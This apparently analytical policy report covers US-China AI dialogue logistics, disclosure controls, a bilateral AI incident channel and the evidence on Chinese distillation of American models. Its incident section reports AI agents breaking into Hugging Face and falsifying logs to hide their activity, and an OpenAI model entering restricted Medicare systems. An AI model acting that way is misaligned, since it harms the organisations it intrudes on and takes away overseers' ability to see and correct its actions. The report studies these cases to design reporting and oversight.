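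Organisers should match delegations by job as well as rank. If one side sends the people who run tests and the other sends diplomats, the testers will have nobody to discuss their work with in detail. A month before the meeting, each side can propose a list of delegates showing who runs tests, who writes the rules, and who can get a decision at home.

Technical staff should make up at least half of each delegation at a meeting on testing. Many of the best testers work for companies and know the most secrets, but people who have published tests can often explain a method just as well. Governments can also get help from companies without inviting them to the meeting. Kimmel recommends asking for public comments before the talks, as the US government did when setting up a US-China Board of Trade.

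With a fixed calendar, the next meeting happens unless somebody cancels it. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported in September that the next round of the bilateral AI dialogue would be in November, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due on 17 November. Two set weeks a year would be better for technical staff than a date that depends on the next summit.

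The two sides should agree beforehand what to publish. Separate accounts, like those issued after the Geneva meeting, let each government tell its public that it stood firm, but leave nothing that either can hold the other to. The two sides should publish at least a joint page listing the subjects discussed, any finished text and the date of the next meeting. Neither side should publish who said what, or delegates will go back to reading out their instructions.

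### Controlling what people disclose

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of leak. One spreads knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, and the other reveals how capable a country's AI already is, against its government's wishes. People may reveal these capabilities deliberately to build trust, or accidentally while talking about something else.

Accidental disclosure is the harder problem, because a remark that seems harmless can reveal sensitive information. A tester who mentions that her company has begun checking for a particular danger suggests that its newest model may pose that danger. A delegation that talks mostly about AI-designed germs may lead others to conclude, rightly or wrongly, that it has seen worrying results. A detailed account of an audit can reveal a model's design or training data.

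To prevent this, each delegation can sort its material into three groups before it travels.

- Public: laws, published standards, company safety policies, research papers and results from open-weight models.
- Shareable after review: unpublished testing procedures, lessons from applying a rule, and draft definitions.
- Never shared: model weights, unreleased scores, questions from tests for weapons knowledge, security arrangements, and unpublished techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

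Anything not yet sorted belongs in the last group until a reviewer moves it. An engineer, an export lawyer and a security official should clear each paper several weeks before the meeting, then read the whole set together, since papers that are harmless separately can reveal something in combination. They should also prepare for questions. Speakers should give the same refusal to a sensitive question whether the answer is yes or no, because a speaker who declines to comment only when the answer is yes reveals it by declining.

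Speakers can explain a method without describing any company's model. They can use an old open-weight model as an example, or an invented one with invented scores. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint testing exercises may need privileged access to models and testing systems, which a partner could compromise. A meeting to compare methods needs no such access, so nobody should bring passwords, run a live demonstration or open an account for a visitor.

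Guest and Williams consider many subjects fairly safe if people keep to public information. These include lessons from regulation, red lines, how accidents might happen, and frameworks for testing models. They also suggest a few technical subjects that are unlikely to make models much more useful, such as detecting when a system behaves oddly. They are warier of discussing how companies protect model weights, or which dangers regulators should tackle first, because an honest answer may draw on unreleased models. Their guidance does not cover the risk that spies will approach participants, so a delegation needs a separate security briefing.

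### What the law allows

Under the US Commerce Department's export rules, a conversation counts as an export when a speaker reveals technology covered by the rules, or source code, to a foreigner. If this happens inside the United States, lawyers call it a "deemed export". Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Whether the speaker needs a licence depends on the technology, the listener's country and employer, and the intended use. An American would probably need one to teach a Chinese visitor to run an advanced chip production line, but almost certainly not to explain why testers repeat their trials.

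The listener's employer matters most if it is on the Entity List, because the speaker may then need a licence even to share technology that other Chinese organisations can receive freely. In 2025 the US government added Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the list. The organisers of a forum on testing might well want to invite both.

Published information falls outside these rules, whoever the listener works for. Information counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from an open website or at a conference open to anyone interested. The rules also exempt fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, provided they have not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or security reasons. A talk in a closed room does not count as publication, so the simplest precaution is to post the cleared papers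 online before the meeting and tell speakers to keep to them. Other laws protect classified information and military technical data, and a company's contracts may forbid disclosures that export law allows.

Chinese participants face limits that are harder to predict. The State Secrets Law covers science and technology as well as defence, and a revision that took effect in May 2024 also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if they leaked. Under the Data Security Law and related rules, an organisation needs a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. Rules of March 2024 exempt academic cooperation data from this assessment if it contains no personal information or important data. China also requires licences to export certain AI technologies. A Chinese delegate who won't answer a simple question may therefore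 be obeying the law.

Such rules can obstruct work that both sides want. In an example from Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, worries about satellite measurements or human genomes could hold up the sharing of climate or disease data. Technical methods can protect private data during training, but both governments would have to trust them. A first meeting on testing can avoid the problem by using only public data.

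The US-China science agreement shows how governments can put safeguards in writing. The two countries first signed it in 1979, and on 13 December 2024 they amended it and extended it for five years. The new version covers only basic research between government bodies. It excludes critical and emerging technologies, and Washington counts AI as one of these. It also strengthens the terms on openness and equal access to data, and adds protections for researchers and a way to settle disputes.

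Organisers of an AI safety forum can copy this agreement's method by stating what the work covers, requiring each side to share comparable data, and agreeing in advance how to handle a complaint. They could not rely on the agreement for permission, because AI is outside its scope.

### A two-day meeting on testing models before release

Bessent said in November that he expected an exchange on testing. In an invented example of that exchange, each side sends two officials, six testing specialists, a lawyer and an interpreter to write a short public note on how to report a test result.

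A month before the meeting, both teams test the same old open-weight model with the same 200 published questions about medical falsehoods, in English and in Chinese. Bucknall and colleagues point out that tests for false content don't have to reveal security secrets, and that testing in several languages benefits especially from international cooperation. Medical questions also avoid an argument over which political statements are false.

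Suppose the American team counts 31 wrong answers in Chinese and the Chinese team counts 12. Both teams gave the same model the same questions, so the difference must come from chance or from how they ran the test. One team may have kept the best of the model's three answers to each question, or graded vague answers more generously. The specialists can find the cause without learning anything about either country's best models.

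**Sample agenda: what each side discloses and withholds**

| Session | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 9:00: rules for testing before release | Published laws, standards and company policies | Models now under review |
| Day 1, 11:00: testing terms in both languages | Draft definitions, with invented examples | Internal documents that use the terms |
| Day 1, 14:00: results of the shared exercise | Scores, settings and grading instructions for the old model | Scores of unreleased models, unpublished ways to raise performance |
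| Day 1, 16:00: test questions that leak into training data | Published methods of detecting them | Companies' training data |
| Day 2, 9:00: repeating trials and reporting uncertainty | Formulas and a specimen report with invented figures | Reports on real unreleased models |
| Day 2, 11:00: what should follow a bad result | Possible responses, such as delay or restricted release | Exact thresholds that are not public, current cases |
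| Day 2, 14:00: using outside testers | Rules on independence and qualifications | Passwords, access arrangements, security details |
| Day 2, 16:00: draft note and next date | The note, once both governments have cleared it | Who said what |

The lawyers sit beside the speakers and can stop an answer without giving a reason. If the specialists need information that nobody has cleared, they write the question down and each side reviews it back home. This is slow, but an answer is hard to take back once given.

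### How meetings fail, and the early signs

Organisers can often see trouble coming:

- Complaints crowd out the work. Chips or sanctions appear in the draft agenda, or opening statements use up the morning.
- A crisis elsewhere stops the talks. China suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, as Kimmel recalls. Early signs are late delegate lists and travel approvals that suddenly take longer.
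- Both sides want to be seen talking and nothing more. Delegates read from prepared texts, specialists drop off the list, and the same agenda comes round again.
- The parties agree on a word and mean different things by it. The two translations differ, or nobody can name a case that the word would exclude.
- The agreement depends on something nobody can check. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed not to support the cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent of" helping their companies compete, and neither government trusted the other to judge intent. A draft that turns on motives has the same weakness.
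- Information leaks. Questions narrow to one company's unreleased model, or a delegate with no testing background keeps asking engineers for their slides.
- An unofficial group loses touch with governments. The same people sign similar statements every year, and no official asks for a briefing.

A missed deadline is the easiest of these signs to act on. If two meetings pass without the note or glossary promised in the mandate, the organisers should narrow the task, change the delegates or stop meeting.

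## Setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents

An incident channel has to let officials who may never have met warn each other within hours. A dialogue that meets twice a year is little help when an AI system breaks into a foreign hospital's network. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up such a channel, but they have published almost nothing about how it will work.

### What the two governments agreed

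Each government described the channel in one sentence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's state visit announced an agreement to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence. The Chinese State Council's English text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has the same phrase with "AI" instead of "SI".

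That one difference could cause trouble. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, while China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". If Washington came to reserve "super intelligence" for the most advanced systems, an American official might decide not to report an accident with an ordinary model, while Beijing expected a report. The two sides can avoid this by defining an incident by what happened, whatever kind of system caused it.

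EconoTimes noted on 17 November that public statements had not settled what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. The statements also did not specify what a notice should contain. The United States had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but neither text limits alerts to such incidents.

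Bessent has since said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. Limiting notification to a government's own models would leave a gap for open-weight models. If a criminal in a third country modified a Chinese model and used it to attack an American bank, Beijing could say that the model was no longer its own.

No later agreement had spelled out these terms by late November. Public accounts of the Shenzhen summit added the understanding on military decisions but gave no details of the channel. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News then reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue. It described the channel as being for "major" emergencies, but the word "major" appears in neither government's September text.

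Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the September summit also produced a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces. An accident with a military drone could fall under both arrangements, so the governments should decide which desk would handle it.

### What should trigger a notice

Two specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo thinks a likely one is an autonomous AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that injure people or do major economic damage. His example is a hospital that has to close because an AI system accidentally attacked its computers.

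An access test triggers notices earlier than a harm test, because an intruder has to get in before doing damage. But it could also trigger many more of them, and a duty officer who receives fifty trivial notices a week may overlook an important one. A harm test produces few notices, but some would arrive only after serious harm, such as a hospital closing.

A government could combine the two tests by sending an urgent notice if an AI system had caused serious harm abroad or still had unauthorised access to something important there. A monthly report would list intrusions that had ended without known harm. The experts could take examples from real cases, which would make the line between urgent and monthly reporting clearer than a definition could.

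Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The cause matters because a country that believes it is under attack may retaliate, whereas one dealing with an accident mainly needs help to stop the damage. Sisson also says both leaders should hear quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or infrastructure of similar importance.

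Chinese specialists share this worry. A text from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that mistrust could lead a government to mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China makes a similar point about malfunctions and proposes incident communication and joint or parallel exercises. In Hong Kong's HK01, Li Yan, who directs a technology institute at a Chinese state think tank, also supports incident notification.

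The cause of an AI incident may still be unknown on the first day. If a government has to classify an incident before reporting it, it will either wait or guess. The first notice should therefore allow "cause unknown" as an entry, with a classification to follow.

### Two real incidents, with a Chinese victim

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

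In the second case, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI said this happened during internal training and evaluation, and that it had found no evidence that the model accessed records tied to individual patients. The model gained access on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

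Suppose the victims had been a Chinese company and China's health ministry, and US law had required OpenAI to tell the federal government within 24 or 72 hours of learning that its agents were responsible.

**What a reporting deadline would have changed**

| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Access began | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI knew its system was responsible | 20 July | Between 1 and 31 August |
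| Time before OpenAI knew | 9 days | 44 to 74 days |
| What happened in reality | Victim disclosed the attack on 16 July | OpenAI told the government on 10 September |
| Latest date for telling Washington, 24-hour rule | 21 July | 1 September |
| Latest date for telling Washington, 72-hour rule | 23 July | 3 September |

A reporting deadline would have helped a good deal in the Medicare case. OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government what it knew, and a 24-hour rule would have cut that to one day. But at least 44 of the 84 days passed before the company knew anything, which no deadline would have shortened. If the intrusion had instead been into a Chinese government health database, and Chinese investigators had found it in July, they would have seen an American system inside. Washington could honestly have replied that it knew of no accident, and Beijing would probably have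 regarded that answer as a lie once the truth came out.

Either deadline would have been too late to help much in the Hugging Face attack. Even under the 24-hour rule, Washington might have had nothing to pass on until eight days after the attack ended. Meanwhile, a Chinese victim would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders falsifying records, and could easily have mistaken the attack for the work of an intelligence service.

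A question from the victim's government might have helped more. Beijing could have sent Washington the times and network addresses of the intrusion by 16 July, and Washington could have asked the large American developers to search their records. OpenAI needed four days to trace the attack after Hugging Face made it public, so a formal question might have saved only a day or two. But it would at least have given Beijing a reason to wait for an answer before deciding that the intrusion was espionage.

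In both cases, the US government would also have to relay the notice. OpenAI could tell Australia directly, but an American company might hesitate to report a security failure to a Chinese ministry. Without a deadline of its own, the government might hold the notice for weeks while departments argued over the wording.

### Designing the channel

#### Reporting at home

Triolo says both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Current rules are uneven. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require most network operators to report serious cyber incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure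 within one. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might hear of it the same day, while Washington might not learn for two weeks whose model was responsible.

A company's reporting deadline should start when it has good reason to suspect its own system, because proof can take much longer. The Medicare case also shows that companies should have a duty to look for incidents. They could record every outside system that their agents contact during training and testing, and check the record each week. An effective weekly check would have found the Medicare access before the end of June.

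#### A desk that is always open

Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue, according to the Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, but neither is likely to have engineers on duty at night. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so an alert sent during the afternoon in one capital arrives in the middle of the night in the other. Triolo expects the work to need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

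National cyber response agencies are another option, since they already handle reports of intrusions at all hours. The American one would be the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. But it was one of the three agencies that accused the Chinese companies in September, so Beijing might prefer a different contact.

The desk needs permanent staff, wherever it is housed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the 2024 Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration because of how it was staffed. Career officials in a standing office would be more likely to stay when a president leaves.

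Notices should be in writing and in both languages, because an interpreter's mistake during a phone call is hard to correct. The hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 carried text for this reason, and its operators sent test messages every hour. A weekly test would probably be enough for AI incidents, as long as each side has to answer it.

#### The first notice

A first notice has to be short enough to write before anyone understands what happened. It could contain:

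- the time the incident began, and whether it is still going on
- the systems affected in the receiving country, identified by network address
- what the sender has done to stop it, and what the receiver can do, such as blocking certain addresses
- the cause, if known, and whether the sending government ordered or approved the activity
- how sure the sender is of each point
- when the next message will follow.

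The notice can leave out the model's design, its test scores and how it got in. It can also leave out the company's name, although the victim will probably work that out.

For urgent cases, the government could send a first notice within 24 hours of hearing from the company and a fuller one within 72 hours. European Union cybersecurity rules set the same two deadlines for important companies and require a final report about a month later. The 24-hour deadline works only if both sides accept that the first notice may contain mistakes.

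#### Questions and answers

The victim of an incident may learn of it first, so each side must be able to start an exchange by asking the other about it. Xi and Obama agreed to something similar in 2015, when they promised timely responses to requests for information about malicious cyber activity and set up a hotline for cases that stalled.

A government that replies with a flat "no" risks being wrong, because a developer may discover its own involvement weeks later. The government would do better to say that it has asked particular companies to search particular dates and has found nothing so far. Each side should also be free to decline to answer.

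In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would include this kind of consultation. It would develop shared definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Its subgroups would include technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Reviewing incidents is worthwhile even if the channel stays small, because the two sides would find out if a deadline was too long or an alert never reached an engineer.

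#### Protecting what is disclosed

Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information. The two governments could agree to use the notices they receive only to defend their systems and investigate the incident. The desk could pass network addresses to the companies at risk and share the rest only with a short list of named officials. Neither government would publish a notice without the other's consent, but a victim could still publish what it had found itself.

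### Lessons from military channels

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In May 1972, the two navies signed an agreement in Moscow on preventing incidents at sea. It required commanders to keep clear of each other's formations, banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, and gave crews agreed signals for announcing their maneuvers. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them.

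Serious incidents became less common after the agreement, and historians generally count it as a success, although American and Soviet ships again manoeuvred dangerously close to each other in the Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. The agreement succeeded in large part because its subject was narrow and because naval officers could discuss a near-collision as a professional matter at the annual reviews.

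The agreement also left out a fixed minimum distance between ships, which the Soviet side wanted and the Americans refused. Officers relied on general rules instead and discussed difficult cases afterwards. American and Chinese experts could likewise start with an imperfect threshold and correct it each year.

The comparison has limits. A captain could see which navy the other ship belonged to, whereas even the owner of an AI agent may not realize that the agent is theirs. The domestic reporting rules matter so much because AI companies, unlike the ships, don't take orders from the governments that sign the agreement.

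The balloon dispute of 2023 shows a different weakness, since one side can refuse to talk. On 4 February, off South Carolina, American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that Beijing said was a civilian airship blown off course. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China declined. Its Defence Ministry later said it had refused because the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for talks between the two militaries.

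The two sides had a way to communicate, but China treated taking the call as a political favour. A government could easily refuse a call after an AI accident too, particularly if its country was the victim and it wanted to show its anger. Written notices reduce the problem, because they arrive whether or not anyone agrees to talk. The two sides could also state in advance that acknowledging a notice does not mean accepting its contents, and let a duty officer acknowledge it. Engineers could then keep exchanging network addresses even if a minister refused a call.

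Godek and Elmgren draw on a more recent precedent, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude that the two countries can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But Beijing has suspended these talks during disputes, so an AI desk should be able to keep working when meetings are suspended.

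### False, revealing and incriminating notices

After a deliberate cyberattack, a government might send a notice falsely calling the intrusion an accident, hoping that the victim would relax its defences. The receiver should therefore check the notice against its own records and keep its defences up while it does so. Lying is also risky for the sender, because the notice gives times and addresses in writing that the victim's engineers can compare with what they saw. If they proved the notice false, the victim would be much less likely to trust the sender's true warnings.

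Honest mistakes are probably the greater danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify logs, so a company could pass on a wrong account in good faith. Investigators should rely as far as possible on records that the agents could not alter, such as those kept by the victim or the company that carried the traffic.

The fear of exposing weaknesses is reasonable, because each government will assume that the other's intelligence services read every notice. But much of a first notice concerns the victim's own systems, and the victim may already have that information. Reporting is harder when an AI system has discovered a flaw in widely used software and nobody has fixed it yet. The sender can then tell the receiver which systems to disconnect, and describe the flaw once a fix is available. This protects the receiver less well than describing the flaw immediately, but the sender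 might otherwise report nothing.

The risk of blame is the most serious of the three objections. A government that sends a notice admits that something went wrong, and the receiver might use the notice to justify sanctions, a lawsuit or hostile press coverage. The two governments can agree that a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility, and that neither will quote one in public or use it as the basis for a penalty. Both would remain free to act on evidence from other sources. No court would enforce this agreement, but a government that breaks it can expect to receive fewer warnings.

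Both incidents above began with an American developer, so Washington might at first send more notices than it received, and American officials could see this as a bad deal. But the United States will also want a warning when one of the powerful Chinese models in wide use causes an accident. Explaining an accident also protects the country that sends the notice, because the other country may strike back if it thinks it is under attack.

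Complaints about copied AI models would quickly ruin the channel. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the agreed text would count a stolen model as an incident. A theft should count if criminals have taken a model that could help them attack a power grid, because both countries would need to prepare. An accusation that a Chinese company trained its model on an American model's answers is not urgent and should go to other officials.

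## Establishing that technology was taken illicitly

An accusation of illicit transfer depends on four findings: what someone took, who took it, which rule they broke, and what part their government played. In a burglary case, finding the missing object in a stranger's house largely establishes the first three. These are harder to establish for unauthorised distillation, because the owner still has its model and gave the model's answers to a customer who asked for them.

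If an engineer collects 50,000 algebra solutions from a competitor's model, the owner's records show the questions and answers, but not whether the engineer trained anything on them. The account may be in a reseller's name. Two rules may also apply, since some American companies don't sell access in China and also forbid customers to train rival models. A student in Beijing who uses one of these companies' models for homework help breaks the first rule but not the second. The Chinese government might have ordered the engineer's collection, encouraged it, known about it or known nothing.

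### The accusations of 2026

The most detailed public accusation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, only about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

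The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which would not look odd for one busy programmer. Anthropic's case therefore relies on signs that the accounts worked together, such as shared payment methods, matching timing and the same narrow kinds of question repeated many thousands of times. It identified the companies from network addresses and the data attached to each request. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

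If Anthropic describes the records accurately, they are good evidence of who sent the requests, but it released no logs for outsiders to examine. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so the totals also depend on how well Anthropic told them apart. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with the accused and used the same post to argue for chip export controls.

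Two of Anthropic's American competitors reported similar conduct that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026). Google described attempts to extract abilities from its Gemini models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Three accounts are stronger evidence than one, although all three companies would gain from restrictions on Chinese rivals.

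The White House took up the charge on 23 April in a memorandum from its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to the heads of federal agencies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". He named no company. According to Asia Times, he also conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He referred to tens of thousands of proxy accounts, which is similar to Anthropic's figure, and outsiders cannot tell whether he had separate evidence or was relying on what the companies had told him. If he was relying on them, the memorandum gave the charge the government's authority but added no new evidence.

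On 22 July Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had used Fable, Anthropic's most powerful model, to help develop its new Kimi K3. He also claimed that Moonshot had built an internal distillation platform that kept changing its means of access to avoid detection (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Moonshot did not respond publicly at the time. According to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026), Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had been used to develop K3. AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot could have used such a recently released model.

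The short interval makes it unlikely that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities, but Moonshot could still have used it. Developers can add another model's answers in the later stages of training, which take much less time than the first.

Outsiders could at least question K3. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude, but it does not show which version of Claude wrote it or how Moonshot got it. The text could have come from answers that people posted online, or from earlier versions of Claude, whose answers Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of collecting. Outsiders can use K3's weights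 to run more tests of this kind, but the weights contain no list of the texts K3 was trained on.

The advisory of 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accuses the three companies that Anthropic had named in February, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) since at least late 2024. It lists American models that the companies used and the skills they wanted, and repeats the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers. None of the six responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

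Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. Later updates to R1 and V3 may explain some of these entries, but not the one for GPT-5. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so training on its answers would not normally count as unauthorised. These may be mistakes in compiling the lists and do not refute the main charge, but an accused company could fairly ask for the records behind each entry.

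The agencies wrote the advisory to help American companies defend themselves, and one of their recommendations was to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers. Suspicion may be enough to justify this, although The Next Web points out that some ordinary customers would get worse answers without knowing it. A finding against a named company needs stronger evidence.

### How much distillation contributed

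The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, was more cautious in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She saw strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but said public information did not show how much it helped them, and doubted that it was the main reason they kept up. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which supports penalties, also found that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one laboratory.

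Both wrote months before the advisory, and the agencies may have secret evidence for their stronger claim. Nothing published since has settled the matter. In October, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reported that Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven China-based laboratories, but that the disclosures still did not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

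The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a model gained. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, made 10,750 training examples from them in two languages, and used these to train an Alibaba model further. Anthropic's figure for DeepSeek, the smallest of its three totals, is 30 times the number of answers those researchers selected, so even that many exchanges could have been useful. A much larger collection might also do little good, because a stronger model's answers do not always improve the model that learns from them, as the think tank IAPS notes in *AI Distillation Attacks*.

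The best test would be to train the same model twice, once with the American answers and once without. If the first version solved 70 of 100 programming problems and the second solved 64, the answers would have added about six points on that test. Only the developer has the data to do this, and repeating the whole training could cost as much as the original. Repeating only the last stage would be cheaper, but would miss anything the model had learned from the answers earlier.

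### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts' standard scale defines "likely" as a probability of roughly 55% to 80%. If the agencies were following that scale, they left a roughly 20% to 45% chance that the government did not know. The Next Web also notes that knowing about the activity is different from directing it. In CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the charge is instead that leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it.

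The significance of Chinese officials' knowledge depends heavily on which officials knew, what they knew and when. Anthropic made its accusations public in February, and the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message in April. The Chinese government has clearly known about the allegations since then. Its knowledge is informative only if it began before the allegations were made, or if officials knew about the false accounts and let them continue.

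There is better evidence that Beijing encourages distillation in general. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that the government promotes distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. But a manufacturer can follow that policy by distilling a Chinese model. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where conduct amounted to intellectual-property theft, according to an American official, but they made no concrete commitments.

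Under articles drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, a state is generally responsible for a private company's conduct if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Knowing about the conduct is not enough to make the state responsible. The US government can reasonably ask the Chinese government to restrain the companies, but the public evidence does not support the claim that the Chinese government took the technology itself.

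**Who asserts what, and what outsiders can check**

| Claim | Who asserts it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| More than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts | Anthropic | Nothing without its records |
| Three laboratories controlled the activity | Anthropic, which says partners confirmed some of it | Staff profiles and product dates, but not the account data |
| Moonshot trained K3 on Fable | White House and three agencies | K3's answers, which suggest some text from Claude |
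| Six companies ran distillation campaigns | Three agencies | Release dates of the listed models, some of which do not fit |
| Distillation is the core of their development | Three agencies | Published research, which does not settle it |
| The Chinese government was likely aware | Three agencies | Policies that encourage distillation in general |

### Which law distillation might break

*America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), by Chinese analysts at Fudan University, states that no clear legal precedent settles whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property. American lawyers could bring several claims, but each has a weakness.

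Breach of contract is the best fit. According to Toner, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the conduct they reported broke their terms of service. But a contract binds only people who agreed to it. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) explains that some developers buy records of other people's conversations with American models. These developers may never have accepted the owner's terms. The usual remedy is compensation for a loss, but the loss would be hard to calculate and the compensation would be hard to collect in China.

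A trade secret is information that has value because its owner keeps it secret. American law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain one, so the use of false accounts would help the owner's case. But studying a product to work out how it was made is lawful, and a company that sells answers to millions of customers would struggle to argue that each answer is a secret. It has a better argument for the hidden reasoning that some models produce before answering. Toner adds that distillation might count as taking a trade secret if it let a developer recreate a competitor's training data. IAPS says a claim over extracted capabilities is possible, but calls it a "novel interpretation" of the law.

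The main American law on computer misuse punishes access without authorisation. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled, in the case of a police officer paid to search a licence-plate database, that someone entitled to use a database does not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer with a genuine account who trained a rival model could rely on that ruling. Someone who used false credentials to get past a ban would have a weaker defence, and according to Just Security, this law may fit such conduct more directly than trade-secret law does.

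Copyright is probably the weakest claim. American copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that writing a prompt does not by itself make someone the author of a model's answer. Large developers' terms also generally give customers any rights in the answers. Distillers do not copy the model's weights, so any copyright in the weights would not help the developer. American developers may not want to make a copyright claim, because they defend their own training on other people's books as fair use.

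For these reasons, "unauthorised distillation" is more accurate than "theft" until a court decides otherwise. The conduct can still be dishonest and harmful, and a government may have good security reasons to oppose it.

### Chip smuggling and insider theft

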